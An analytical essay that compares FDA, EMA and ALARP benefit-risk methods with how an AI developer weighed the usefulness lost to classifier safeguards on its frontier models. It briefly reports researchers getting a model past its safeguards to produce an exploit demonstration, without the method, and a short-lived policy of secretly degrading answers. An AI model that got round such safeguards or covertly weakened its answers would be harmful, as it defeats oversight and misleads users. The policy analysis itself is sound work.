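# Drug and medical device benefit-risk assessment as a model for weighing AI capability lost to safeguards

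## What is being weighed, and by what kinds of test?

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day, and the companies that build them usually withhold some of their models' capabilities from the general public. In June 2026, when the company Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a biologist who asked it a textbook question about cell membranes would probably have received the answer from a weaker model. A classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, would have flagged the question simply because it concerned biology. Anthropic explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it blocked nearly all biology requests at first because its tests indicated that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and because dangerous biology requests are often hard to tell from harmless ones. Anthropic has since narrowed the block,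 but it kept strong biology safeguards on the version it announced in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

Whoever decided that the biologist's loss was worth accepting had to weigh the risk that the block removes against the use that it takes away. Nobody wants a model that answers no questions, which is useless to a weapon-maker and everyone else, or a model without any restrictions, which serves the weapon-maker as well as the biologist. The hard part is deciding how much lost use a given reduction in risk justifies. Medical regulation and British health and safety law have worked on similar choices for decades, in different ways.

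### Risk removed

Safety regulators define a risk as the likelihood that a harm will happen, together with how bad it would be. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes a risk from a hazard, which is anything that can cause harm, such as water on a staircase. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the same two-part definition for AI, and gives the example of a company that releases a model and thereby accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon.

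On this definition, a model's skill in virology is a hazard. The risk it creates depends on who can use it and what they could have done without it. Anthropic calls help towards serious harm "uplift" if a malicious person could not have found that help elsewhere, for instance with a search engine. A safeguard, meaning any measure that lowers the risk from an AI model, is justified only by the uplift it withholds. Blocking the question about cell membranes removes almost no risk, because any library has the answer.

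Residual risk is the risk that remains after a company has applied its safeguards. Classifiers miss some dangerous requests, and people look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past the safeguards. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough to catch before anyone used them at scale. HSE takes the same view of factories and building sites, where it says the only way to eliminate the risk of an activity is to stop the activity. Asking how much risk remains and what it would take to remove more is therefore usually more useful than asking whether a model is safe.

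### Use lost

A benefit is the good that a product does for people, such as pain relief, extra years of life, or a finished piece of research. Lost functionality is the share of an AI model's benefit that a safeguard removes or degrades for legitimate users.

How much a user loses when a request is flagged depends on how the system responds. Some systems refuse outright, while others pass the request to a less capable fallback model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the user then sees a notice, and a label on the reply identifies the model that wrote it. With a fallback, the loss is the difference between the answer the user got and the one the stronger model would have given. For the cell membrane question, it may be nothing. For the design of a gene therapy, it could be large. The fallback model is safer to offer because it can do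 less, so in dangerous fields the same gap in capability that protects the public also deprives the researcher of a better answer.

Much of the loss comes from false positives, which here means legitimate requests that a safeguard treats as dangerous. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for requests outside the range that its classifier is supposed to catch. That range deliberately includes "dual-use" work, which could serve either a beneficial or a harmful purpose. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires scientists to grow the pathogen that the vaccine is meant to stop, and a classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher's question about this is working as Anthropic intended. The request still counts as a false positive here, because the researcher is legitimate and loses just as much as if the block were an error. The total may therefore be larger than a developer's own count.

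In a hypothetical example, a model receives a million biology questions a month, 100 of them from people trying to build a weapon. A strict classifier flags 99 of those 100, along with 20% of the legitimate questions. A looser one flags 95 of the 100, along with 3% of the legitimate questions. The strict classifier therefore sends about 200,000 legitimate questions to the weaker model, and the looser one sends about 30,000. Switching to the looser one returns about 170,000 legitimate questions to the stronger model and lets four additional dangerous ones through.

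Flagged requests are easy to count, but the counts measure neither the risk removed nor the usefulness lost, so we can't tell from them alone whether this is a good trade. The four requests might come from a hobbyist who would have failed anyway, or from a well-funded weapons programme. The 170,000 might be mostly homework that the weaker model handled well, or they might include a few hundred from people close to a new treatment.

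The exchange rate between lost use and added safety can also change. A more accurate classifier can cut false positives without letting more dangerous requests through, and Anthropic reports spending several weeks rewriting its classifier's rules and retraining it to achieve this. Because such improvements take time, the loss from a broad block can be measured against two alternatives. Compared with the same model without safeguards, a broad block reduces use. Anthropic argues that the actual alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while the safeguards improved, and that the broad block gave people more use than that would have. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the second no longer justifies the broad block once a narrower one that works as well is ready.

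### Two kinds of test

Medical regulators ask whether a product does more good than harm. In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finds it safe and effective. Under the FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023), showing that a drug is safe means showing that its benefits outweigh its risks, since any drug can have adverse effects. This judgment is called benefit-risk assessment, and it always concerns a stated use and a stated population. A drug with severe side effects may be approved for a deadly cancer that has no other effective treatment, but the same side effects would probably rule out a pill that healthy people take as a precaution. Assessors also consider how uncertain the benefits and risks are, and any measures that could reduce the risks. The European Medicines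 Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, makes the same basic comparison.

In Britain, employers and operators of hazardous sites have to reduce the risks they create to a level that is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). For example, if an engineer proposes a blast wall for a chemical works that already has alarms and relief valves, the operator has to build it unless the sacrifice, meaning the money, time and trouble involved, is grossly out of proportion to the risk the wall would remove. The wall is still compulsory if the sacrifice only somewhat exceeds the benefit. According to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not. HSE has no formula for cases between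 these extremes and relies on judgment case by case. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, written for major-hazard sites, HSE subtracts from the sacrifice whatever the operator itself gains from the measure, such as lower costs for replacing plant.

Most employers never do this weighing. HSE's inspectors usually check whether a workplace follows recognised good practice, and return to first principles mainly when the situation is complex or the technology is too new to have any good practice. Frontier AI seems to be too new in this sense, so anyone who applied ALARP to it would often have to do the weighing in full. HSE concedes that this is difficult because people do not usually measure risk and sacrifice in the same units.

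The two approaches would judge different things in the case of the invented classifiers. A regulator following the medical approach would treat the model and its classifier as one product for a stated group of users, and judge whether that product does more good than harm. Under ALARP, the strict classifier is an additional safety measure on top of the looser one. The developer would have to adopt it unless diverting 170,000 questions was a grossly disproportionate sacrifice for stopping four dangerous ones. This assumes that other people's poorer answers count as part of the developer's sacrifice, which is far from obvious when the sacrifice consists of money, time and trouble.

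Koessler and colleagues list ALARP as one of several "risk acceptance criteria", the conditions under which an organisation will accept a risk. A regulator can also set a numerical ceiling, require the best available technology, or let the people at risk decide by giving or refusing consent. Koessler and colleagues caution that choosing among these criteria may reflect an ethical viewpoint, which the people choosing rarely spell out. They also name three decisions that anyone setting an acceptable level of AI risk has to make: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far the cost of reducing the risk should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Benefit-risk assessment is a developed method for making the first decision, and ALARP for the second.

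### Why look to medicine

Withdrawing an effective medicine can harm the patients a regulator is meant to protect. DocCheck, a German medical news site, describes a Parkinson's drug that was withdrawn because of its effects on the liver and returned to sale after patients protested vehemently. The liver damage was a real reason for concern, but the withdrawal also deprived patients of a treatment they valued.

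*The risks of risk aversion in drug regulation* (Eichler, Bloechl Daum and colleagues, 2013), whose authors included the EMA's executive director and its senior medical officer, argues that the damage from approving an unsafe drug is much easier to see than the damage from being too cautious. Excess caution does harm through treatments that people never receive, and often nobody is in a position to protest. Miller and Henderson, writing about American drug policy, describe the same two errors and stress that either can be dire for patients.

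Gaffney (2013), in *EMA: Opportunity Costs of Risk-Averse Approaches Must be Taken into Account by Regulators*, sets out an argument that extends beyond the single drug under review. Research budgets are finite. If a regulator demands another trial to reduce the uncertainty about one medicine, patients wait longer for it, and the company has less to spend on a second medicine that might have done more good. Past some point, further vigilance prevents little additional harm while the delays and lost research keep growing, so the public ends up worse off. Eichler and colleagues, who called the medicines that are never developed "the unseen", wanted regulators to be free to count these opportunity costs openly, both when they set standards of evidence and when they decide on individual drugs.

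Senior regulators still had to ask for this in 2013, which suggests that the counting was far from complete, and one drug restored after protests does not establish how often caution does more harm than good. Eichler and colleagues acknowledge that critics have attacked drug agencies for tolerating too much risk as well as too little. Still, these agencies have to weigh forgone benefit in public, with lives at stake on both sides. The parallel with biology safeguards is close to literal. Anthropic said in August 2026 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research and drug development, so one harm from its safeguards may be delayed medicines.

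Drug benefit-risk assessment may not suit decisions about AI safeguards. A patient who takes a risky drug usually stands to gain from it and personally bears most of the danger. The biologist gains from a stronger model, but the people a biological weapon would kill gain nothing from the biologist's access and never agreed to the risk. Drug regulators do consider harm to outsiders, as with addictive painkillers, but they built their method mainly around people who weigh a cure against its side effects. ALARP was developed for dangers that employers and plant operators create for others. Can benefit-risk assessment guide a developer or regulator deciding how much of a frontier model's usefulness to give up for a given reduction in risk, or is ALARP the better fit?

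## How much use do AI safeguards take away, and who weighs the loss today?

Benefit-risk assessment and ALARP both need an estimate of how much usefulness users lose to a safeguard. Among frontier AI models, Claude Fable 5 has an unusually full public record of this loss, because Anthropic changed the model's safeguards repeatedly between June and November 2026 and gave figures for most of the changes.

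### Fable 5 from June to November 2026

On June 9, Anthropic launched one model in two configurations. It released Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5 used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, as well as distillation, which means training another model on a model's answers to copy its abilities. When a classifier detected any of these, Anthropic's next most capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the reply. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

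Biology users lost the most. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, and Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced groups, and it had evidence that the new model could do real scientific work. In one test, models of this class beat specialised protein software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the way a virus's outer shell assembles. The viruses tested are used to deliver gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic placed the underlying model just below its threshold for help with novel biological weapons, but called this judgment much less clear than for earlier models. It said it added the new biology classifiers because of its remaining concern.

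One safeguard, invisible to users, covered work on building frontier AI models, such as designing the systems that train them. Anthropic added it because it feared speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. According to the original wording, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective, for instance by altering the prompt or steering the model's internal activity. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes the company's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

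Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about AI development now go openly to an Opus model. The revised system card no longer gives the 0.03% estimate.

That percentage was tiny, but it doesn't show how much harm was done. Users who see a fallback notice can rephrase the question, try another company's model or complain. If a safeguard weakens answers without notice, users can't tell it from a weak model and may trust a bad answer. Hidden weakening also makes outside tests less reliable, because testers don't know what caused a poor result.

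Anthropic suspended access to the model for all users from June 12 to July 1, because the US government had barred foreign nationals from both versions under export controls and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order came after Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

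Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, several of them much weaker, and all eight produced the same demonstration. The company still trained a stricter classifier, which stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how many more. If Anthropic's tests were sound, the change removed very little risk, because the same help was available elsewhere, and it took away some use from ordinary programmers. It presumably also helped end the suspension, in which case users regained far more than they lost.

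The Amazon technique had reached requests within what Anthropic calls the safety margin. These are requests that the company believes are harmless but has its classifiers block anyway, so that a user who gets slightly past the boundary still finds nothing dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It chose to accept these false positives, and a more accurate classifier would not remove them unless the company also narrowed the margin.

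In August, Anthropic loosened the biology safeguards, reporting that a retrained classifier had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. Fable 5 now answers most questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework, and gives doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which by then was the newer Opus 5.

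Anthropic then loosened its cybersecurity safeguards on September 1, when it released Fable 5.1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, the company promised users of Claude Code, its programming tool, about 60% fewer interventions per session from these safeguards. Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for vulnerabilities, which helps people who defend software, but requests to write exploits still go to an Opus model. The biology safeguards did not change.

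The latest release, Fable 5.2, came out on November 9 and keeps strong safeguards in both fields. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos 5.2 through two verification programmes, which Anthropic says it has recently expanded.

### Counting what gets blocked

Refusal and fallback rates are the easiest measures to collect, and most of Anthropic's figures are of this type. The rates depend heavily on whether they are counted per request or per session. If a session contains 20 requests and each has an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a classifier, about 4.9% of sessions (1 − 0.9975²⁰) will have at least one fallback. A developer could describe the same safeguard as affecting one request in 400 or nearly one session in 20.

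An average fallback rate also doesn't show how the loss is distributed among users. A 5% rate could mean that every user gets a fallback now and then, or that one user in 20 gets one every time. At launch, Fable 5 was closer to the second case for anyone working in biology. The recorded rate can also fall while the loss stays the same, if biologists learn that the model won't help them and stop asking.

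What happens after a block also varies by product. Anthropic argued at launch that an answer from Opus is a far better experience than a refusal, and users of its web and mobile apps get that answer automatically. But developers who build software on the company's main programming interface get a refusal by default and have to set up the fallback themselves, according to the Anthropic system card.

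The number of false positives depends partly on which requests are permitted. According to the September announcement, the new cyber safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model may now look for vulnerabilities. So some of the improvement came from permitting more kinds of work, and some from identifying prohibited work more accurately. Users gain either way, but permitting a new kind of request may add risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the company widened the safety margin because the new model was better at cyberattacks. The company still expected fewer false positives than at Fable 5's launch, though it expected the safeguards to trigger more often than on Opus 5.

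Over-refusal benchmarks avoid some of these problems by using a fixed set of prompts that look dangerous but aren't, and counting how many the model refuses. XSTest, which Röttger and colleagues published in 2023, has 250 such prompts, including a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. Because the prompts stay the same, the results don't change when users leave, and testers can compare models.

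Over-refusal tests cover only the questions their designers thought to include. In the same system card, Anthropic reported very low rates of over-refusal for Fable 5 on topics such as its usage policy and user wellbeing, and introduced a classifier that diverts most biology questions. A model can answer every harmless question that sounds alarming, such as how to kill a computer process, and still be unavailable for most of a virologist's questions.

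### Scoring the answers

Task scores come closer to measuring usefulness because they record whether the work got done. Comparing Fable with Mythos isolates the effect of safeguards unusually well because the two share the same weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks that a model carries out by itself, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Leaving aside random variation between runs, the safeguards kept the model from completing about one in 12 of the tasks it could otherwise have completed, a substantial loss on a benchmark of ordinary technical work.

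Older comparisons are harder to interpret. Fable 5 scored 42.0% on the same test and Opus 5 scored 52.3%, although Fable 5 belongs to the more capable class of model. Fable 5's stricter safeguards may explain part of the gap, but Opus 5 is also newer. A Mythos 5 score would separate the two causes, but Anthropic did not publish one alongside these.

The measured loss also depends on how a benchmark scores blocked tasks. In Anthropic's September results, any task on which the safeguards intervened scored zero on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. On most of the other benchmarks, an Opus model took over and could still earn the points. A zero treats the block as a refusal, while a fallback score reflects only the gap between the two models. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Fable 5 with the fallback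 on and placed it four points ahead of Opus 4.8, the fallback model. Fable's score would probably have been lower without the fallback.

The mix of tasks is another reason two benchmarks can disagree about the same model without either being wrong. The classifier that Anthropic added in July fires during coding and debugging, so it should lower scores on a test full of debugging and hardly change them on a test of office work. AInauten's *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks* relays a report that scores fell roughly 10 points from the June version. They fell most on tasks that involve monitoring live software and held up better on tasks that connect one system to another. The figure is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of the size of the loss, but the uneven pattern is what one would expect from a safeguard that targets only some subjects.

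On public voting sites, visitors compare two anonymous replies and pick the one they prefer, without a fixed answer key. The results reflect a safeguard's effect only if visitors ask about a restricted subject and can tell a good answer from a mediocre one. Few visitors can judge answers about how to design a gene therapy.

Blind comparisons by specialists are more informative. In one conducted before launch, Anthropic's scientists preferred molecular biology hypotheses from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. So when the classifier sends a biologist's request to Opus, the biologist probably loses something that an expert would notice. The judges worked for the developer, though, and the 80% figure doesn't show whether the preferred hypotheses were slightly better or much better.

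### What the blocked work was worth

A full measure of lost functionality would weight each flagged request by how much the block cost the user:

Lost functionality = number of legitimate requests flagged × average drop in value per request

Anthropic's figures almost all measure the number of requests affected. The August update shows how much that can leave out. Suppose the original biology classifier diverted 100 legitimate requests, of which 85 were everyday questions and 15 were professional research questions. If the weaker model's answers were worse by one unit of value on each everyday question and by 50 units on each research question, the total loss would be 85 + 750 = 835 units. An update that no longer diverted any of the everyday questions would cut fallbacks by 85% but the loss by only about 10%.

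The real values are unknown, but the direction is right, since the update left professional research blocked. In September Anthropic described the same 85% more narrowly than in August, as a drop in how often the classifiers fire on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. By that description, the figure does not measure researchers' losses.

Some evidence suggests that those losses are large. Anthropic said that Mythos 5 had sped up parts of its own experts' drug design work by around 10 times, and that nine of 14 protein targets had produced strong candidates for further study. With Mythos 5.1, nearly half of the proteins that the model designed to bind a chosen target did so in laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10–15% in the field. However, the developer chose to publicise these results, and a protein that binds its target is still far from being a medicine.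 A tenfold gain in one early step may save little time overall if clinical trials still take years.

The Anthropic system card describes another test, in which biologists, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without an expert in plant disease outscored all three teams that had one. Anthropic read this as the strongest single sign that the model might replace the rare expertise needed for a novel weapon. Because the task was to protect food, the result is equally a sign of what a plant scientist at a small institute loses when the classifier is triggered.

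Some safeguards take away use without blocking any requests. At launch, Anthropic began to keep all traffic on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days to detect attacks spread across many requests. A company whose rules forbid such storage would have lost all use of the models, and a count of fallbacks would not have included this loss. After customers complained, Anthropic began developing a system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure, and it is letting eligible customers use Fable with no retention until the system is ready.

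### Narrower classifiers and verified access

Some safeguards take away less use than Fable's first biology block did. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested a narrower system aimed at requests related to chemical and biological weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computation. A successor that Anthropic described in early 2026 refused about 0.05% of real traffic and needed only a small fraction of the earlier system's extra computation.

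The added computation means higher prices or slower answers for every user, including those who never ask about biology. The refusal figures are far lower than Fable's 5%, but they count individual requests, whereas Anthropic counted sessions for Fable. They also come from systems that only have to recognise weapons questions, which makes it easier to keep false positives low than when a classifier has to block most of a science.

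A less dangerous model needs fewer restrictions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reports that biology questions to Opus 5 trigger no fallback, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field, and that its cyber safeguards fire less often than Fable 5's. A biologist whose questions are blocked on Fable 5 can use Opus 5 instead, so the block can't take away much more than the difference between the two models. That difference may grow or shrink as Anthropic's general models improve, depending on whether the restricted model pulls further ahead.

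Verified access restores the full capability to people the developer has checked. In June, Anthropic said some biomedical researchers could join such a programme within weeks. On September 1, twelve weeks after launch, it announced it had enrolled the first participants in its life sciences programme and expected to open enrolment more widely soon. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

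The loss from such a programme falls on the people outside it, including researchers in other countries, small laboratories without the staff to handle an application, and anyone still waiting for a reply. The September announcement gives no figures for applicants, rejections or waiting times. A developer that reported only the fallback rate among its approved users would leave out most of the loss.

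### Who decides

Anthropic made most of these decisions itself. It judges risk through a formal process in which specialists assess what a model can do and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, approves of most of the resulting decisions, but describes the marginal judgments as ultimately "a function of vibes" and wants the company to specify what test result would have crossed the next biology threshold. Anthropic seems to weigh the loss of use even less formally. It consulted outside experts when it rewrote the biology classifier's rules, and it presented the September changes to price, data storage and safeguards as a response to customer feedback.

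Customer feedback is a reasonable guide to the losses of people who pay and complain, but it misses what Eichler and colleagues called "the unseen", here the medicines that researchers never develop because they couldn't use the better model. Anthropic also has commercial reasons both to loosen safeguards and to keep them. Each false positive may lose it a sale, while the restriction on AI development protects both the company from competitors and the public from a faster race. An outsider can't easily tell how much each of those two protections influenced the decision to restrict.

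The US government has become a second decision-maker, although its power to vet models is in dispute. It forced the June suspension, its testers examined the new cyber classifier before the July return, and it helped develop the access programme for biologists. Anthropic's account of the suspension describes the risk that prompted the order, but mentions no official estimate of what users would lose during 18 days without the model.

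Published safety frameworks give lost use little formal weight. Anthropic defines its biological thresholds by whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make a known weapon, or stand in for the scarce experts needed to create a new one. Neither definition includes the model's value to legitimate researchers, though that value plainly affected the decision to release the model. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from novel weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model, and released it because it wanted people to have the model's other abilities.

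Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the release of a highly capable model depends on whether its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. That test does not include benefits, although the company's internal safety advisers are asked to keep their recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as they can. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind similarly looks for evidence that severe risks have fallen to an acceptable level. Google's broader AI principles, however, commit the company to developing AI where the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks.

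Of the four, Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was the most open to taking benefits into account. Meta said it would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and release advanced models. However, it set its thresholds by catastrophic outcomes and offered no method for comparing benefits with risks.

European law largely doesn't address the usefulness lost to AI safeguards. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers of these systems must reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and must judge the remaining risk acceptable. The article doesn't define "acceptable" or mention benefits to users. It does provide for an appropriate balance in how providers carry out the required measures, which might leave some room to consider lost functionality. Taken alone, the feasibility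 wording is stricter than ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), because a measure can be technically feasible even when its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

Frontier models fall under a separate part of the Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how their developers can comply. Anthropic wrote its own compliance framework partly to meet this code. A company that signs the safety chapter defines tiers of risk, chiefly by what a model can do, adds a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risks acceptable; the criteria don't include benefits. The chapter's introductory principles encourage developers to find targeted methods that reduce a risk while keeping useful capabilities, such as biosecurity measures that don't unduly restrict biomedical work. Anthropic attempted this in its August update. But the code gives no guidance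 on how much biomedical work a developer may block while the better method is unfinished.

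## How do the FDA and EMA decide that benefits outweigh risks?

The safety frameworks that AI developers publish offer no method for weighing the usefulness lost to safeguards against risk. Medicines law requires a similar comparison, and the FDA and EMA have each developed a standard way to make it.

### The legal tests

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States needs substantial evidence, in both quality and quantity, that the drug has the effect the company claims. To judge safety, the FDA compares the drug's benefits with its risks for the uses described on its label, so it can still reject an effective drug that does too much harm. In 2012, Congress required the FDA to adopt a structured framework for weighing benefits and risks, but specified that this would not change the criteria for approval.

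For medical devices that need its approval before sale, the FDA weighs "any probable benefit to health" against "any probable risk of injury or illness". Its *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019) explains that a benefit or risk generally counts as probable, rather than purely theoretical, only if valid scientific evidence supports it. This evidence doesn't have to come from patients. Engineers can test an implant until it breaks or simulate many years of wear, and their results may influence the decision more than a short clinical trial does. Under a similar rule for AI, a regulator could count a harm that has never happened, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, but only if tests of the model gave good evidence for it.

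European law states the comparison most directly. Under *Placing on the Market*, the part of the EU's medicines directive that covers authorisation, regulators must refuse a medicine if its risk-benefit balance is not favourable or if the company has not adequately substantiated that it works. Directive 2004/27/EC defines the balance as an evaluation of the medicine's positive therapeutic effects in relation to its risks to patients' health or public health. This definition excludes price and environmental harm, although the directive recognises environmental harm as a risk for other purposes. The EMA's committee for human medicines gives an opinion on each application, and the European Commission makes the formal decision.

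The EU has just adopted new laws to replace this legislation. They enter into force on 23 December 2026, and most of their provisions apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The new laws keep the basic test, as a text of the new directive from the Council of the European Union calls it a fundamental principle that only medicines with a positive benefit-risk balance are authorised.

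### The FDA's framework for drugs

None of these laws specifies how to compare, say, a few extra months of life with a risk of liver damage. FDA reviewers set out their reasoning in a grid called the Benefit-Risk Framework, which has four rows and an overall conclusion. One column records the evidence and its uncertainties, and the other records the reviewers' conclusions and reasons. This separation lets a critic accept the data and still dispute the reviewers' judgment.

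The top row covers the condition the drug is meant to treat. Reviewers describe who has it, how it progresses and which of its effects matter most to patients. The second row covers current treatments, including drugs that doctors already prescribe outside their approved uses and treatments that are not drugs. Reviewers look for patients who don't respond to these options or can't tolerate the side effects. Both rows have their own uncertainties. For example, if doctors don't know how a rare disease normally develops, they will find it hard to tell whether a drug has slowed it.

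Reviewers then turn to the drug itself. In the benefit row, they consider how well the companies designed their trials, whether the trials measured something that patients care about, how large the effect was and how long it lasted. They look for differences between patients, because a cancer drug with a modest average effect may give a few patients many extra years. They also ask whether the results will hold for people whom the trials largely left out, such as older patients with several illnesses.

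The risk row covers how severe each side effect is, how often it occurs, whether it is reversible, and whether doctors could predict it or catch it early. Reviewers also consider how confident they are that the drug caused it, and what may go wrong once the drug is on sale, when doctors are likely to monitor patients less closely than in a trial. The row also covers risk management, so reviewers judge a drug together with its precautions, such as label warnings, and assess whether these would work in practice.

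In the conclusion, they consider the rows together. Timing can matter a great deal, since a drug may cause harm within days but take years to help. It also helps if patients can tell quickly whether the drug is working. Someone who gets no relief from a painkiller can stop taking it, which limits exposure to its risks, but someone taking a drug to prevent a stroke can't tell whether it has helped.

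The framework has no scores, weights or formula, so two reviewers could write the same thing in the evidence column and reach opposite conclusions, though each would have to explain their reasoning.

### Severity and alternatives

The two rows on the disease and its existing treatments come first because they show what would happen to patients without the new drug. Suppose a disease kills 40 of every 100 patients within a year. A new drug prevents 15 of these deaths, but its side effects kill three patients, so 28 die. If no other treatment exists, the drug saves 12 lives per 100 patients. If an older drug already cuts deaths to 26, switching to the new one would cause two more deaths. If the disease killed nobody, only symptom relief could justify the same three deaths from side effects.

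The FDA describes two of its past decisions that follow this logic. It refused to approve an implanted heart monitor that reduced the time patients spent in hospital for heart failure by about three days. Implanting the monitor required two days in hospital, so the net gain was about one day, which did not justify the risk of surgical complications. Similar devices already offered a similar benefit without implantation. The FDA approved a device for a very rare and rapidly fatal cancer, even though the trial indicated, with some uncertainty, only that it worked as well as the standard treatment. The device had less severe side effects, and the patients had very little time left.

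A decision that depends on the available alternatives can become outdated. The FDA warns that its weighting for a type of device may change once other treatments arrive, so approval of one device doesn't guarantee approval of a later one of the same type. Decisions about AI safeguards would also become outdated, probably sooner, because the arrival of a comparable unrestricted model reduces both the harm a safeguard prevents and the capability users lose to it.

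### One decision for everyone

Approval makes a drug available to a whole group of patients, so the FDA has to judge its effect on the group. In another hypothetical case, 1,000 people have a disease, and a new drug greatly helps 100 of them and does nothing for the other 900. It also causes permanent liver failure in 3% of those who take it. If doctors can't tell who will benefit, all 1,000 people take it and 30 suffer liver failure. If a blood test can identify the 100 who will benefit, only they take the drug. They get the same benefit, but only about three people suffer liver failure.

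The FDA might well approve this drug only if the test is available. The agency says it will refuse a drug that would do more harm than good in the intended population as a whole, even if some patients benefit and want access. Refusal is most likely when the benefit is small or varies widely, the harm is serious and irreversible, and doctors can't predict either. The agency considers evidence about which risks patients would accept, but a patient's willingness to take a risk is not enough on its own for approval.

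The FDA can often avoid refusing a product by limiting approval to the patients with the most to gain, approving a lower dose that keeps most of the benefit, or requiring precautions beyond those on the label. These measures can make the benefits outweigh the risks, so the FDA rarely has to choose between unrestricted sale and a ban.

### A device that passes and a test that might not

For devices, the FDA uses a longer list of factors:

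- On the benefit side, reviewers consider the type of benefit, its size, how likely a patient is to experience it, and how long it lasts.
- On the risk side, they consider how severe, frequent and lasting the harmful events are, including complications of any surgery. For diagnostic tests, they add the harm that follows from false positives and false negatives.
- They then consider the certainty of the evidence, the nature of the disease, patients' reports of their own health, patients' attitudes to the risks, and the available alternatives. They also ask whether training or labelling could reduce the risks, what the company could learn from data collected after approval, and whether a new technology meets a need that nothing else does.

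Reviewers consider both the size of a benefit and how likely patients are to experience it. A large benefit may justify approval even if few patients experience it, while a small one usually has to reach many. Reviewers answer a set of questions on a worksheet, and if the proposed use doesn't pass, the worksheet's instructions are to consider a modified use.

The FDA illustrates the method with a hypothetical implant for patients with a severe, chronic condition who have tried everything else. In the trial, surgeons implant the device in every participant but switch it on in only half. The results suggest that a patient has a 75% chance of a substantial benefit. Surgery carries a 1% chance of death, and fewer than 3% of patients suffer harm from the device afterwards. The device normally stays in the body for life, so it could still break or cause a reaction after it is switched off. The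 trial followed patients for only one year, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts.

Among 1,000 patients, about 750 would benefit substantially and 250 would have surgery without that benefit. Ten would die from the operation, and up to 30 would suffer later harm. The FDA can't restrict the implant to the 750 because nothing in the data predicts who they are, but it can limit the surgery to specially trained surgeons, which should lower the risk. The company has also provided evidence that most patients would accept these odds, since their symptoms are severe and other treatments have failed. The FDA concludes that it would probably approve the device.

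This amounts to 75 patients helped for every surgical death, but the FDA doesn't decide by the ratio alone. In another of its hypothetical examples, a company offers a blood test for women whose mammograms look suspicious enough that doctors would normally recommend a biopsy. Of the 400 women in the study, 228 test negative and can wait a few months for further checks. Of these, 225 do not have cancer and three do. The test therefore spares 75 women an unnecessary biopsy for every cancer it misses, the same ratio as before. But the FDA says it might refuse to approve this test, and would probably consult an outside panel before deciding.

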